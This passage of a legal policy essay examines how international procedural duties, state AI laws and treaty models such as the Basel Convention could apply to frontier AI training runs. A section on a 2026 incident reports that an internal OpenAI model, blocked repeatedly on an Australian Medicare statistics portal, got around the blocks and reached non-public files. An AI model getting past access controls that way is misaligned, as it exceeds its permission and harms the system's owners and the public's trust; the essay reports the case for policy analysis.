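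California's law is harder to judge from the outside because the legislature exempted incident reports, internal-risk assessments and whistleblower reports from the state's public records law. The first official summaries, with names removed, are due on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm ZwillGen. The public therefore had no official count of incidents during the law's first year, although developers may have good reasons to keep the details of a security failure secret.

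Some politicians in Washington oppose the state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws the administration considered onerous. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so SB 53 and the RAISE Act stand unless a court strikes them down or Congress overrides them. The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, which probably makes a broad override less likely.

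Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, reports that Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill in September that would create a permanent AI safety board and allow federal civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. A 30-day breach would then cost the developer in the example at most $7.5 million, about 2 per cent of the cost of the delay. One advantage of a daily penalty over a single fine is that it keeps growing until the company does the missing assessment.

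### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened the first binding treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, requires each country that joins it to adopt measures for assessing, preventing and reducing the risks AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Where appropriate, these measures must include testing AI systems before their first use.

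The treaty imposes almost no consequences for failing to do this. It creates no court and no fines. Member states report to a conference of the parties, which can discuss their reports and make recommendations, and they settle disputes by negotiation or another peaceful method they choose. Each state can also decide how far to apply the treaty's rules directly to private companies, as long as it otherwise addresses the risks from those companies in a way that fits the treaty's purpose. Like the AI Act, the treaty largely exempts research and development.

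One provision comes close to a substantive limit by requiring each state to assess whether it needs a moratorium or a ban on uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. But a state that makes this assessment and decides against a ban has still complied.

The convention may still help governments that want to comply, because it gives officials a common list of steps, but it puts little pressure on a government that prefers to leave its AI companies alone. The AI Act is stronger mainly because the Commission can act directly against a company without waiting for the company's home government.

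### Whether disclosure changes what developers do

Kierans and colleagues argue that documentation can make developers safer even without a regulator to enforce it, because American courts can use it to judge negligence. A company cannot defend itself just by showing that its rivals were equally careless. In a classic 1932 case, the court held that a tugboat's owner should have equipped it with a working radio receiver, even though most tugs lacked one, because a receiver was cheap compared with the cargo that was lost. If a developer's records show that it knew of a danger and ignored a cheap precaution, an injured person has a much better claim. Records also help a careful developer prove that it was careful, and insurers may offer it better terms.

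This argument is good for developers that expect to be sued for damage. It is weaker for a skipped assessment that leads to no harm, because a negligence claim normally requires an injury. It is also weaker for the worst outcomes. A developer that causes a catastrophe may be able to pay for only a small part of the damage, so liability for the rest gives it no extra reason to take care. A company that worries about lawsuits may also write down less. SB 53 reduces this problem by requiring certain documents and protecting employees who report catastrophic risks.

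Critics say these laws let developers set their own limits and then report on whether they have kept to them. The open letter to EU leaders objects that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and calls for officials who can check claims about computing power and test results. Kierans and colleagues share part of this worry, citing research on Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster, where companies followed formal procedures while overlooking "uncomfortable knowledge" about serious dangers.

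The criticism fits the American laws better than the European one. California can ask whether a developer followed its framework, but it has no clear power to say that the framework allows too much risk. The Commission can test the model itself and require changes if it finds a serious risk, so the developer's own definition of acceptable risk is not final. This difference matters in practice only if the Commission is willing to test models, and by late November 2026 its public steps had not gone beyond requests for information.

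Disclosure will probably improve safety most where a precaution is easy to take and leaving it out would look bad, for example by making a company finish its tests or report an incident to the authorities. It is much less likely to make a company withhold a profitable model, because the company decides what its framework forbids and can revise it when a new model approaches the limit.

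## An interstate claim over a frontier AI training run

The AI Act and SB 53 let a regulator act against a company. A government that fears a model under development in another country has no such power over the developer, so it would have to complain to the state that hosts the work. No government has sued on this basis, so the case here is hypothetical.

A company in State A begins a 90-day training run for a model that it expects to outperform all existing ones. State A has required no impact assessment and told no other government. On day 30, State B learns of the run from a leaked document. It protests, gets no useful answer and sues State A on day 40, before the model has harmed anyone.

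### Finding a court

The International Court of Justice can hear State B's claim only if State A consents, and neither of the two countries that host most frontier developers accepts the Court's general jurisdiction. The United States withdrew its acceptance in 1985, while Nicaragua was suing it for supporting the Contra rebels. The People's Republic of China has never accepted the Court's general jurisdiction, and in 1972 it disowned the Nationalist government's declaration accepting it. Either country could consent to a single case, but a government that kept its training run quiet is unlikely to.

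Both also hold a veto in the UN Security Council, which can enforce the Court's judgments. In 1986 the United States vetoed a resolution calling on it to comply with the judgment Nicaragua had won against it.

State B would have a better chance against the United Kingdom, which has made a declaration and is home to Google DeepMind. But since 2017 the British declaration has excluded any dispute unless the claimant notified the government of it in writing at least six months before filing. A 90-day run would be over by then, so the claim might come too late. So suppose that State A has made a declaration without that condition.

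The UN General Assembly could also ask the Court for an advisory opinion on AI, which would not require any state's consent. The opinion might settle whether the customary duties cover training runs. But it would not bind State A, and the Court took more than two years to deliver its climate opinion after the request.

### Whether State A broke a duty

State A would argue that the duties to assess, notify and consult do not apply to a training run. Courts developed them to deal with environmental damage, and the Prevention Articles are limited to physical consequences. A training run consumes electricity and produces a file. Any danger comes mostly later, from what people do with that file or what the model does.

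State B could draw on two recent papers in reply. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues from the human right to life that a state must address threats to life, including threats from AI, that arise on its territory and reach people abroad, much as the Inter-American Court of Human Rights has held for environmental damage. In *Can International Law Limit Our Technological Imagination?* (2025), Sulyok argues that the harm-prevention rule already limits what states may do with technologies that would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, before any damage occurs. On her most ambitious reading, a state might have to give up a technology that is incompatible with the rule.

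Neither paper settles the point. Sulyok leaves open whether research requires the same level of care as deployment, and State A would argue that training is research. The limit to physical consequences is also a serious obstacle to the claim. State A probably has the better argument at present, but what follows assumes, for the sake of argument, that it loses.

On that assumption, State B can easily prove that the assessment is missing. It also has to show that a risk of significant harm was foreseeable when the run began. Governments' own documents would help. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), a Forbes article that the Geneva Centre for Security Policy republished, finds that policymakers in very different political systems worry about the same dangers, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and systems that their operators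 can't control. It also finds a rough consensus that models trained with about 10²⁶ operations or more deserve extra scrutiny. If the run is above that level, State A will struggle to argue that a risk was unforeseeable.

State A would weaken its position by answering that its law requires no permit and so it never authorised the run. Article 6 of the Prevention Articles requires a state to have a system of prior authorisation for the activities the articles cover. If the articles reflect custom and extend to AI, a state without such a system is in breach before any run starts. The United States would be in this position. According to GCSP, an executive order of June 2026 asks developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to some models before release, but compliance is voluntary and the order rejects mandatory licensing.

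The claim over the missing notice is harder to make, because in 2015 the Court would not rule on notification where the state had made no assessment. State B would cite the more generous wording of the 2025 climate opinion.

State B must also show that it is an injured state. Under Article 42 of the Responsibility Articles, it qualifies if State A owed the notice to it individually, or if the breach specially affects it. This is harder to show than in a river dispute, where the affected neighbour is obvious, because a dangerous model might threaten every country equally. If the duty protects only a common interest of all states, State B cannot claim reparation for itself, though that claim is worth little without damage.

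### An order before the run ends

Argentina waited almost four years for judgment on the mill, as did Nicaragua for judgment on the road. Costa Rica waited just over five years for judgment on the canals. In the time Argentina waited, the company in State A could complete its 90-day run about sixteen times and would probably have replaced the model several times.

Courts decide requests for interim measures much faster:

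| Case | Days from request to order | Result |
|---|---|---|
| LaGrand (1999) | 1 | Execution to be postponed |
| Jadhav (2017) | 10 | Execution to be postponed |
| MOX Plant (2001) | 24 | Cooperation ordered, plant not suspended |
| Singapore's land reclamation (2003) | 33 | Joint study ordered, works allowed to continue |
| Costa Rica's road (2013) | 63 | No measures |
| Pulp Mills (2006) | 70 | No measures |
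| Nicaragua's canal (2010–11) | 110 | Personnel to leave the disputed area |

State B sued with 50 days of training left. It would get an order in time if the Court moved as quickly as in the first four cases, but not if it took as long as in the other three. The two fastest orders protected prisoners facing execution, a harm that judges can recognise as irreparable without expert evidence. State B would have to persuade the Court to treat a training run with similar urgency.

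State A would rely on the 2006 order in Pulp Mills, arguing that training the model harms nobody and that the Court can always order its deletion later. State B has a better answer than Argentina had because, unlike a mill, a finished model can be copied in hours, and no court can get it back after publication or theft. State B could therefore show a risk of irreparable prejudice more easily, at least if the developer plans to publish the weights or guards them poorly.

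A halt would also be less disruptive than it might seem. Developers save copies of a model at intervals during training, so they can resume without losing the work already done. They would lose time, and would have to leave some very expensive chips idle or use them for other tasks.

Even so, the Court would probably prefer something milder. It could order State A to share information with State B, start an assessment and prevent the developer from publishing or selling the model until the Court rules. Malaysia obtained similar measures over Singapore's reclamation works, and such an order would be useful even after training had finished. Interim measures could therefore close much of the gap, but mainly by delaying the model's release.

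They can't help a state that does not know about the run. State B has its 50 days only because of a leak. Without the leak, it would probably have learned of the model when the company announced it, and State A's failure to give notice would have protected it from a lawsuit over that failure.

### Deleting the weights

Suppose the Court orders no interim measures and finds for State B four years later. State B asks for restitution, which would require the developer to delete the weights and every copy saved during training.

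The US Federal Trade Commission ordered something similar in 2021, when it required Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, to delete facial recognition models it had built with its users' photos. The Commission had accused Everalbum of deceiving those users, and its complaint concerned how the company had obtained and used the photos, so the models were products of the misconduct. State B, however, can complain only about a missing study, so the causal objection that protected Upland's factory also protects the model.

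State A would also argue that deletion is disproportionate. That argument is strong on the day training ends, when the weights may represent hundreds of millions of dollars of computing. After four years the model is probably obsolete, so deleting it would cost little but would also do little for State B.

No order can guarantee that every copy of the weights is deleted. If the weights exist only on the developer's servers, State A can compel deletion, but outsiders cannot be sure that the company kept no backup. If the company has supplied the weights to cloud providers in other countries, State A needs help from those countries' governments. If the company has published the weights, or someone has stolen them, deleting every copy is practically impossible. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model only to approved researchers. Within about a week someone had posted the weights online,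 and Meta's takedown requests did not remove them from circulation.

Article 35 excuses a state from restitution that is materially impossible, and a court would have to apply this exception to a model whose weights have been published. Compensation would normally replace restitution, but State B has no loss to claim for. The rule therefore favours developers that release their weights early, whose models State B is also least able to contain.

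Deleting the model would also leave the company with what it gained from the training run. It may have trained smaller models on the large model's answers, and its engineers will remember which methods worked, which no court order can undo. A court could extend the deletion order to the smaller models, but the further it went, the less clear it would be where to stop.

State B should ask for a more limited remedy. While the weights are still private, the Court could require State A to have them secured, carry out the missing assessment, consult State B and then decide whether the company may release the model. This combines the review the Court ordered in *Avena* with the stay it added in *Jadhav*. State A could still approve the release.

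A guarantee about future runs might help State B more than any order about this one. State B could ask the Court to order that no run above a stated size begin without an assessment and a notice. By the time of judgment, State A may have hosted a dozen unassessed runs. That would be a much worse record than Costa Rica's single road, and it would weaken the Court's usual presumption of good faith. If the Court kept to its usual practice, however, State B would receive only a declaration.

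### The cost of skipping the step

A government deciding whether to require an assessment could roughly estimate the legal risk of skipping it by multiplying the chance that another state sues by the chance of losing and by the severity of the remedy.

The numbers here are invented for illustration. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that another state brings a case the Court can hear, and a 50 per cent chance that State A then loses. A declaration would cost State A $20 million in legal fees and embarrassment. A halt would cost it $2 billion in idle hardware and delayed sales.

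| | Declaration | Halt |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the remedy | $20 million | $2 billion |
| Expected cost of skipping the step | $2 million | $200 million |
| The same, if the chance of suit is 1 per cent | $0.1 million | $10 million |

Suppose also that a quick assessment and notice would cost $50 million, including the cost of a short delay. If the worst outcome is a declaration, State A saves money by skipping them, even if it is certain to be sued and lose. If the Court is likely to order a halt, complying is much cheaper.

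The last row is closer to the position of the United States or China, which other states can hardly sue. For them, even the threat of a halt is worth only $10 million, so consent to jurisdiction matters as much as the choice of remedy.

The formula overstates the effect of a halt because it assumes that the order arrives during the run and that State A obeys it. If the chance of both is only one in five, the expected cost falls from $200 million to $40 million, and State A is again slightly better off skipping the step.

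The result also depends on how demanding the procedure is. If State A had to wait the full six months for replies, complying might cost $1.5 billion. A halt costing $2 billion would then deter State A only if the chance of facing it were above 75 per cent. If a court only sometimes makes a state wait out the delay it avoided, the state still has a reason to take the risk. Domestic fines have the same weakness when they are small or unlikely.

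Governments do not really decide like this. Some would pay a good deal to avoid a public finding that they broke international law, so $20 million is too low a figure for them. A government that believes it is in a race for military advantage may ignore all these sums.

### The Medicare portal

A real incident in 2026 closely resembled the invented case. On 18 June, an OpenAI research team was using an internal model to look up public spending on medicine. The model was repeatedly blocked on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said in *Press conference* (2026) that it got around the blocks and reached non-public files. The portal held general statistics, and neither the government nor OpenAI found evidence that the model had seen anyone's personal records.

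The government heard nothing for twelve weeks. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), based on documents tabled in parliament, reports that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September, using an address for security tips from the public. The agency noticed the email the next day, and the prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email was sent. OpenAI attributed its delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

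The incident strengthens State B's argument that a system can reach across a border before its developer releases it, because OpenAI was testing the model internally. The incident does less to show that the risk is physical or the harm significant. Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) quotes the acting prime minister, Richard Marles, as calling the impact "relatively minor".

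The agent's conduct should not be attributed to the United States, because OpenAI is a private company and nothing suggests that the US government directed the agent. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) sets out the rules on attribution. If a state's own organ uses an AI system, the state is responsible for what the system does, however autonomous it is. If a private company uses the system, the state is responsible only if it directed or effectively controlled the operation. Even financing and equipping the company, choosing its targets and planning the operation would not be enough.

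The United States could be held responsible only for its own failures. Australia could argue that the United States had not required OpenAI to assess the risks of testing agents on the open internet. It could also cite Article 17 of the Prevention Articles, which requires a state to warn others of an emergency without delay and by the fastest means available. An email to a public inbox twelve weeks later would be a poor way to perform that duty. But Australia would have to show that the United States knew, or should have known, in time to send a warning, and OpenAI itself apparently noticed only in August. It would also be hard to call a look at general health statistics an emergency.

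Australia appears not to have invoked any international duty. Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He also asked for advice on whether anyone had committed an offence and whether to refer the matter to the federal police. According to PM&C's *Terms of Reference*, the government's review concerned Australia's own arrangements for such incidents. A few days before the disclosure, Albanese had signed a joint statement that AI must be developed "in line with international law" (Information Age, *Albanese backs global push for tighter AI safeguards*), but the statement was general and made no accusation. In his speech to the UN, he cited the incident as a reason for stronger safeguards (ABC Color, *Albanese reclama ante la ONU "salvaguardas" para la IA tras la infiltración*, 2026).

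This is understandable, because the United States, unlike Australia, has not accepted the Court's general jurisdiction, the damage was slight, and the legal theory is untested. The two governments were also already arguing about technology. TimesLIVE's *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) describes American anger at Australia's ban on social media for children under 16. A claim against the United States would have added to that dispute with little prospect of a remedy.

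Pressure on the company produced quicker results. OpenAI apologised on 29 September and promised an Australian task force to help prevent similar attacks, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026). In November the government accepted 18 recommendations from its review. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the government plans to create a regulator with power to penalise companies for failing to report cybersecurity incidents "rapidly" or to allow independent checks of their models.

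The review also suggested a new offence for a company that fails to take reasonable steps to prevent its model from doing harm. None of this will affect the June incident. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) relays a Guardian report that OpenAI will face no criminal penalties for it. According to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

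### What procedural duties could still achieve

State B's prospects look poor, but procedural claims have some advantages over claims for harm. The simplest is that a procedural breach is easier to prove. Nicaragua could not prove harm from the road but easily proved the missing assessment, and harm from an AI model would often be harder to trace than the road's sediment. Tran (2026) points out in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* that injured people are at a disadvantage when they have to prove what caused their loss, because AI systems are opaque and many companies may be involved in building and using one.

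Before any damage occurs, a procedural claim may be the only kind with a record of success. Argentina and Nicaragua each won a binding finding on procedure alone. By contrast, Sulyok wrote in May 2025 that no judgment had yet found a breach of the forward-looking part of the harm-prevention rule without material harm. The climate opinion has since helped claims under that part of the rule, but it is only advisory.

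Notice also has effects outside court. A government that knows about a powerful model before its release can repair its own systems, warn hospitals and banks, or raise the matter with its allies, and its public can object. The government may also be able to pressure the developer. When the Medicare incident became public, OpenAI and Anthropic had partnerships in large Australian data centres that still needed government clearance, according to TimesLIVE. A state in that position can make approval conditional on better information without going to court. A small country where no AI company wants to build will not have this option.

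Australia's reaction suggests that even a late and badly addressed notice can change policy. The government announced a review within two weeks of the email and had accepted the review's recommendations within two months. It was already under other pressure to legislate on AI, so the notice probably sped up its plans more than it created them.

A warning can also help a later claimant. Suppose that State B writes to State A before the run, naming a particular danger, and the model causes exactly that damage two years later. A state is responsible only for harm that it knew or should have known its activities might cause, and State A could no longer claim that nobody had thought of the danger. Without such a letter, the United Kingdom had the much harder task in Corfu Channel of using circumstantial evidence, such as how closely Albania watched its coast, to establish what Albania knew.

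In claims against the developer, too, a recorded warning from a foreign government can help only after somebody has suffered damage. Kierans and colleagues argue that the accepted standard for building a frontier model already includes full records of testing and a plan to halt if the risk becomes unacceptable. If a company received such a warning and its records show no response, a court could count that against the company.

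### Secrecy and competitive pressure

The most practical objection is that State A can comply while telling State B very little. Article 14 of the Prevention Articles lets a state withhold information that is vital to its national security or to the protection of industrial secrets, though it must still cooperate in good faith and provide as much as it can in the circumstances. Nearly everything State B would want to know about a frontier model, such as its training methods or its ability to find software vulnerabilities, could fall under one of these exceptions. A court might not help State B either. In Corfu Channel, the United Kingdom refused to produce certain naval orders, and the Court declined to draw any conclusion from the refusal.

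State B would also struggle to check what it was told. Argentina could see the mill across the river, but a data centre looks much the same from outside whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions. A false notice could therefore go undetected unless an employee spoke up.

An early assessment may also reveal little. Developers don't know precisely what a model will be able to do until they have trained it, and Tran argues that even sophisticated advance studies can't reliably anticipate harms that appear only in use. These are good reasons not to rely on a single study before the run, but weaker reasons to reject assessment altogether. A state could require new tests at fixed points during training and again before release. That would fit Judge Donoghue's view that due diligence continues through every phase of a project.

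Competition is a deeper problem. A factory upstream gives Upland no military advantage over Lowland, but a government may believe that the first country with a much better AI model will gain one over all others. It will then expect a six-month standstill to help its rivals. Tran thinks that an AI arms race increasingly shapes international relations and makes it hard to agree on binding liability rules. American policy in 2026 supports this view. In his September speech to the UN, President Trump rejected calls for countries to rein in AI together, according to AAP News' *'Wait and see': PM unfazed by Trump call to let AI rip*.

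Giving notice might even make the race worse. If State A announces that it is about to train the most capable model yet, State B may speed up its own programme instead of asking for consultations. But without notice, State B may assume the worst and hurry anyway. It is hard to say which effect would be larger, and it probably depends on whether the two states already trust each other enough to believe a notice.

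States also have not agreed on what a notice should contain or who should send it. Oweke argues in *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global?* that differing national rules make it harder for governments and companies to apply shared standards of responsibility when AI causes harm across borders. State A could believe in good faith that its voluntary testing scheme was an adequate assessment, while State B, whose own law is stricter, could think it was not an assessment at all.

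These objections are stronger against notice before training than against notice after an incident. Telling Australia that an agent had entered its portal would have revealed little to OpenAI's competitors, and Australia needed to know at once to close the gap. GCSP proposes a common deadline of about 72 hours for reporting serious incidents, and finds rapid-reporting rules in American states and in China. If that deadline had run from 12 August, when OpenAI had recorded the incident, Australia would have known by 15 August, almost four weeks earlier than it did, but the agent would still have entered the portal in June.

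## Treaties that forbid an activity until the procedure is complete

States can avoid the problem that Argentina and Nicaragua faced if they write the consequence of skipping a step into the treaty. The Basel Convention of 1989, which governs international shipments of hazardous and household waste, forbids an exporter to send a shipment until the importing country agrees in writing. If the exporter sends it anyway, the exporting country must ensure that someone takes the waste back or disposes of it properly, even if the waste has harmed nobody. Researchers have proposed AI treaties with similar rules, but no government has adopted one.

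### How the consent procedure works

Article 6 of the convention, reproduced in InforMEA's *Basel Convention on the Control of Transboundary Movements of Hazardous Wastes*, sets out the procedure:

1. The exporting state notifies the importing state in writing, or makes the exporter do so. It also notifies any country the waste will pass through.
2. The importing state replies in writing. It can consent, consent with conditions, refuse or ask for more information.
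3. The importing state confirms that the exporter has a contract with a disposal company, and that the contract requires environmentally sound treatment.
4. Each transit country that belongs to the convention has 60 days to reply. The exporting state must wait for its written consent too, unless that country has waived this requirement in advance.
5. Only then may the exporting state let the shipment leave.

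Silence from the importing state never counts as consent, whereas under the 1975 river treaty the works could go ahead if the neighbour raised no objection. The importing state can also refuse outright, a veto that the International Law Commission was careful not to give a neighbour. The difference is easy to justify, because the waste enters the importing state's own territory, while Uruguay built its mill on Uruguayan land.

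Under Article 9, a shipment is illegal traffic if it leaves without notice, without consent or with consent obtained by fraud, or if it differs in a material way from its documents. A claimant can prove any of these from the paperwork and the contents of a container. (Deliberate dumping is also illegal traffic.)

The remedy depends on who was at fault. If the exporter or producer of the waste was at fault, the exporting state must have the waste taken back within 30 days of learning about it. If return is impracticable, it must have the waste properly disposed of another way. If the importer or the disposal company was at fault, the importing state has 30 days to deal with the waste. The countries can agree to extend either deadline. If nobody can establish fault, they must cooperate to dispose of the waste as soon as possible.

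This rule avoids both arguments that defeated Lowland's claim to restitution. Tunisia, for example, does not have to prove that it would have refused a shipment if asked. Nor can the exporting state object that return costs too much for the benefit, since the only exception is impracticability. Article 8 also requires return when nobody has broken a rule, if the parties to an approved shipment cannot complete their contract and find no other sound way to dispose of the waste.

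An amendment to the convention, in force since December 2019, bans the wealthier countries it covers from sending hazardous waste to other countries, even if the receiving government agrees. The parties explained that shipments to developing countries carry a high risk of unsound treatment. They evidently did not trust the consent procedure to prevent this, so they added a substantive limit.

### Italian waste in Tunisia

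Between May and July 2020, ships took 282 containers of waste from Campania, the region around Naples, to the Tunisian port of Sousse, according to GAIA's *Illegal Shipments of Italian Municipal Waste to Tunisia*, a statement by environmental groups. ENACT (2022), a research project on organised crime in Africa, puts the total at nearly 7,900 tonnes. The Tunisian importer had declared the waste as plastic scrap for recycling, but it was household waste, which Tunisian law does not allow into the country. Customs officers seized the containers that summer.

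The seizure may have prevented much larger shipments. Mideast Environment (2023) reports that the importer had signed a €5 million contract to dispose of up to 120,000 tonnes, of which the 282 containers held less than 7 per cent.

Tunisia did not have to show that the waste had polluted anything. The dispute that held up the return was about money, though Italy might have argued that Tunisia had to deal with the waste because the Tunisian importer was at fault for making the false declaration. According to *Italian Waste*, an investigation by the Tunisian news site Inkyfada, the Italian exporter refused to pay for the return and wanted the Campania region to do so. Two regional courts ruled the company's appeals inadmissible. The waste was due to go back on 24 March 2021, but 212 containers were still in the port after that date.

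Tunisia had released the other 70, and a fire damaged them in December 2021. The two governments signed an agreement on 11 February 2022. The Maghreb Times reports that 213 containers left eight days later on a Turkish ship chartered by the Italian authorities (the sources differ by one container). In January 2023 the governments were still discussing the rest.

Tunisia therefore got back about three-quarters of the containers without going to an international court, much more than Argentina or Nicaragua obtained. But the return took about 19 months from the last delivery, and the 30-day deadline seems to have had little effect. Tunisians had protested in Sousse, and members of the European Parliament had asked the European Commission, in *Illegal shipment of waste between Italy and Tunisia*, how it would make Italy repatriate the waste immediately. Without this pressure the containers might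 have stayed longer.

A financial guarantee could have settled who paid. Article 6 lets the importing state require insurance or a bond for each shipment. This works best with exporters that follow the procedure, because a company that passes off household waste as harmless scrap will not usually post a bond for it.

There is little good evidence on how well the convention works overall. Mideast Environment reports that the global waste trade has grown despite stricter rules, but that could be because the world produces more waste and ships more of it lawfully. ENACT describes legitimate-looking contracts that hide illegal dumping, and says that some countries receiving European waste lack the technical means to recycle it. Nobody can count the fraudulent containers that customs officers never open. The procedure also has gaps, such as countries defining a transit state differently. The Basel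 Convention's *Convention text* page describes guidance that the parties adopted on this in 2022.

The convention is probably better at deciding who must deal with an illegal shipment once someone finds it than at preventing fraud. That is still useful, because Tunisia and Italy might otherwise have spent those 19 months arguing about whether the waste was dangerous.

### Modified organisms

The Convention on Biological Diversity's *The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety*, a treaty on genetically modified organisms, has a looser version of the same rule, with no deadline and no remedy unless the affected country asks for one. Under Article 25, a country that receives an illegal shipment may ask the country of origin to take back or destroy the organisms and pay for doing so. A shipment is illegal only if it breaks the national rules a country has adopted to carry out the protocol, so the article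 gives less protection to countries with weak rules.

Article 25 does have one advantage for AI, in that it treats destruction as an equal alternative to return. Seeds multiply once a farmer has planted them, so sending back the original sacks may achieve nothing. Returning a model's weights may likewise achieve nothing once other people have copied them.

### AI treaty proposals

No treaty in force makes an AI developer wait for permission. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) points out that the Council of Europe's convention is the only binding treaty on AI and contains no duty aimed specifically at general-purpose models. Researchers have been drafting stricter treaties since at least 2023, when *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a moratorium that borrowed from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties.

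*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed draft. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that considers superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at every mental task) a threat to human survival.

The draft treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a limit that at least 50 models had already exceeded by mid-2025 and a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, a country must report it in advance and give the treaty's technical body access to all the code and data. Training may not begin until American and Chinese inspectors at the site have both approved it in writing.

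If a country finds a run above these thresholds that did not go through the procedure, it must report and halt the run, which can resume only with the technical body's approval. The draft also presumes that any unauthorised development that breaks its training limits is an attempt to create superintelligence, so nobody has to show that the model is dangerous. It is unclear whether this presumption covers a run that needed approval but stayed below the threshold for the ban. The drafters should settle this, because an attempt to create superintelligence can lead to sanctions and, as a last resort, to cyberattacks or military strikes on data centres.

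Inspectors would check compliance mainly by tracking chips. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations. On the same assumptions, about 390 could do it in a month. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether anyone could reliably find a hidden cluster of even 1,000 chips, but they think intelligence agencies could probably locate a site of around 10,000. A run of 10²⁶ operations would need about 13,000 chips for three months. The largest runs would therefore be much easier to catch than runs just over the limit.

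The draft treaty would also be hard to enforce against the two most important countries, the United States and China. Both are first members of the council that runs the treaty, and the council decides by consensus, so either could block a surprise inspection of its own facilities or a finding against itself. The other could still act alone, since the draft lets any member take "Protective Actions" on credible evidence, subject to later review by the same council. The United States and China would therefore restrain each other mostly by threats, and the written procedure would bind smaller countries more firmly than it bound them.

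The legal basis for those threats is doubtful too. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to an armed attack, and few international lawyers would regard a training run as one. A treaty also cannot take away the rights of a country that has not joined it.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a milder treaty based on assessment. National AI safety institutes would set a computing threshold, and models above it would need audits of their capabilities and of the developer's security and risk management. Governments would verify compliance by monitoring the supply of computing power, and an international body might carry out inspections. The institutes could pause development if they found the risks unacceptable. But a pause that depends on such a finding has the same weakness as the EU's recall power, since a developer that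 skips the audit leaves the institutes with less evidence of risk. The treaty should therefore treat a missing audit as sufficient reason to pause development.

Incident notification is the least restrictive option. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a national system in which companies would quickly report serious incidents to a government agency, for example through a 24-hour telephone line, and the threat would then be contained. The system would not limit what a company may build. The 1986 nuclear accident convention, cited in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026), is an international precedent. It requires a country to give immediate notice of an accident that could affect other countries.

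A duty of this kind begins only after the first incident, so it cannot restrain the activity that causes that incident. A treaty could still attach a consequence to late notice, for instance by requiring the developer to suspend the model until the developer has sent a full report and the affected country has closed the gap. Such a rule would have given OpenAI a reason to write to Australia sooner.

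### A clause that would have changed Pulp Mills

The 1975 river treaty already contained a standstill, but it did not state what would happen if a country ignored it. A clause along the following lines would have filled the gap:

1. Neither country may authorise, build or operate works that could significantly harm the river until it has assessed them, sent the other country the full assessment and consulted it. Talks held while construction continues do not count.
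2. The other country has 180 days to reply. If it does not reply, the works may go ahead. If it objects, the two countries have another 180 days to negotiate, and then the planning country may decide.
3. If the planning country skips any of these steps, its permit has no effect. Both countries will presume that the works breach the duty to protect the river, unless a completed assessment, checked by independent experts, shows otherwise.
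4. Construction and operation must stop until the planning country has completed the missing steps and decided again. It may not rely on the money already spent as a reason to approve the works.
5. Points 3 and 4 do not apply to small errors that deprived the other country of nothing important. Work needed to avert an immediate danger to life may start at once, with notice on the same day.

Under this clause, the permit that Uruguay gave Botnia in February 2005 would have had no effect. That would have concerned Botnia's lenders, since few banks will finance a large mill without a valid permit. If Botnia had gone ahead anyway, Argentina could have asked for interim measures in 2006 to protect its right to have construction halted. Each month of building would have infringed that right, so Argentina would not have needed to predict what the mill would discharge into the river.

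The final judgment would also have been different. The Court held that Uruguay's breach ended when the talks failed in February 2006. Under the first point of the clause, those talks would not have counted because Botnia kept building during them, so the breach would still have been continuing in 2010. Argentina could then have obtained cessation. The inconclusive evidence about pollution would also have counted against Uruguay, which would have had to produce a proper assessment before the mill could run again.

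The mill would probably have reopened, perhaps with the extra stage of effluent treatment that Argentina wanted. But Uruguay might have had to close a finished mill for up to a year, which costs far more than waiting a year before building one. The clause would therefore have given Uruguay a strong reason to follow the procedure, without giving Argentina a veto.

### Objections

A country that wants to build freely can refuse to sign. This is a serious problem for AI, because claims under customary law are so weak that countries outside a treaty would face little restraint. The Basel Convention partly solves this problem by barring its members from trading waste with outsiders except under a separate agreement with equally sound standards, so a country that stays out loses business. The convention has at least 189 parties, according to the United Nations' *Basel Convention on the Control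 of Transboundary Movements of Hazardous Wastes* (1989). The United States has never ratified it, though, and trades waste under separate agreements.

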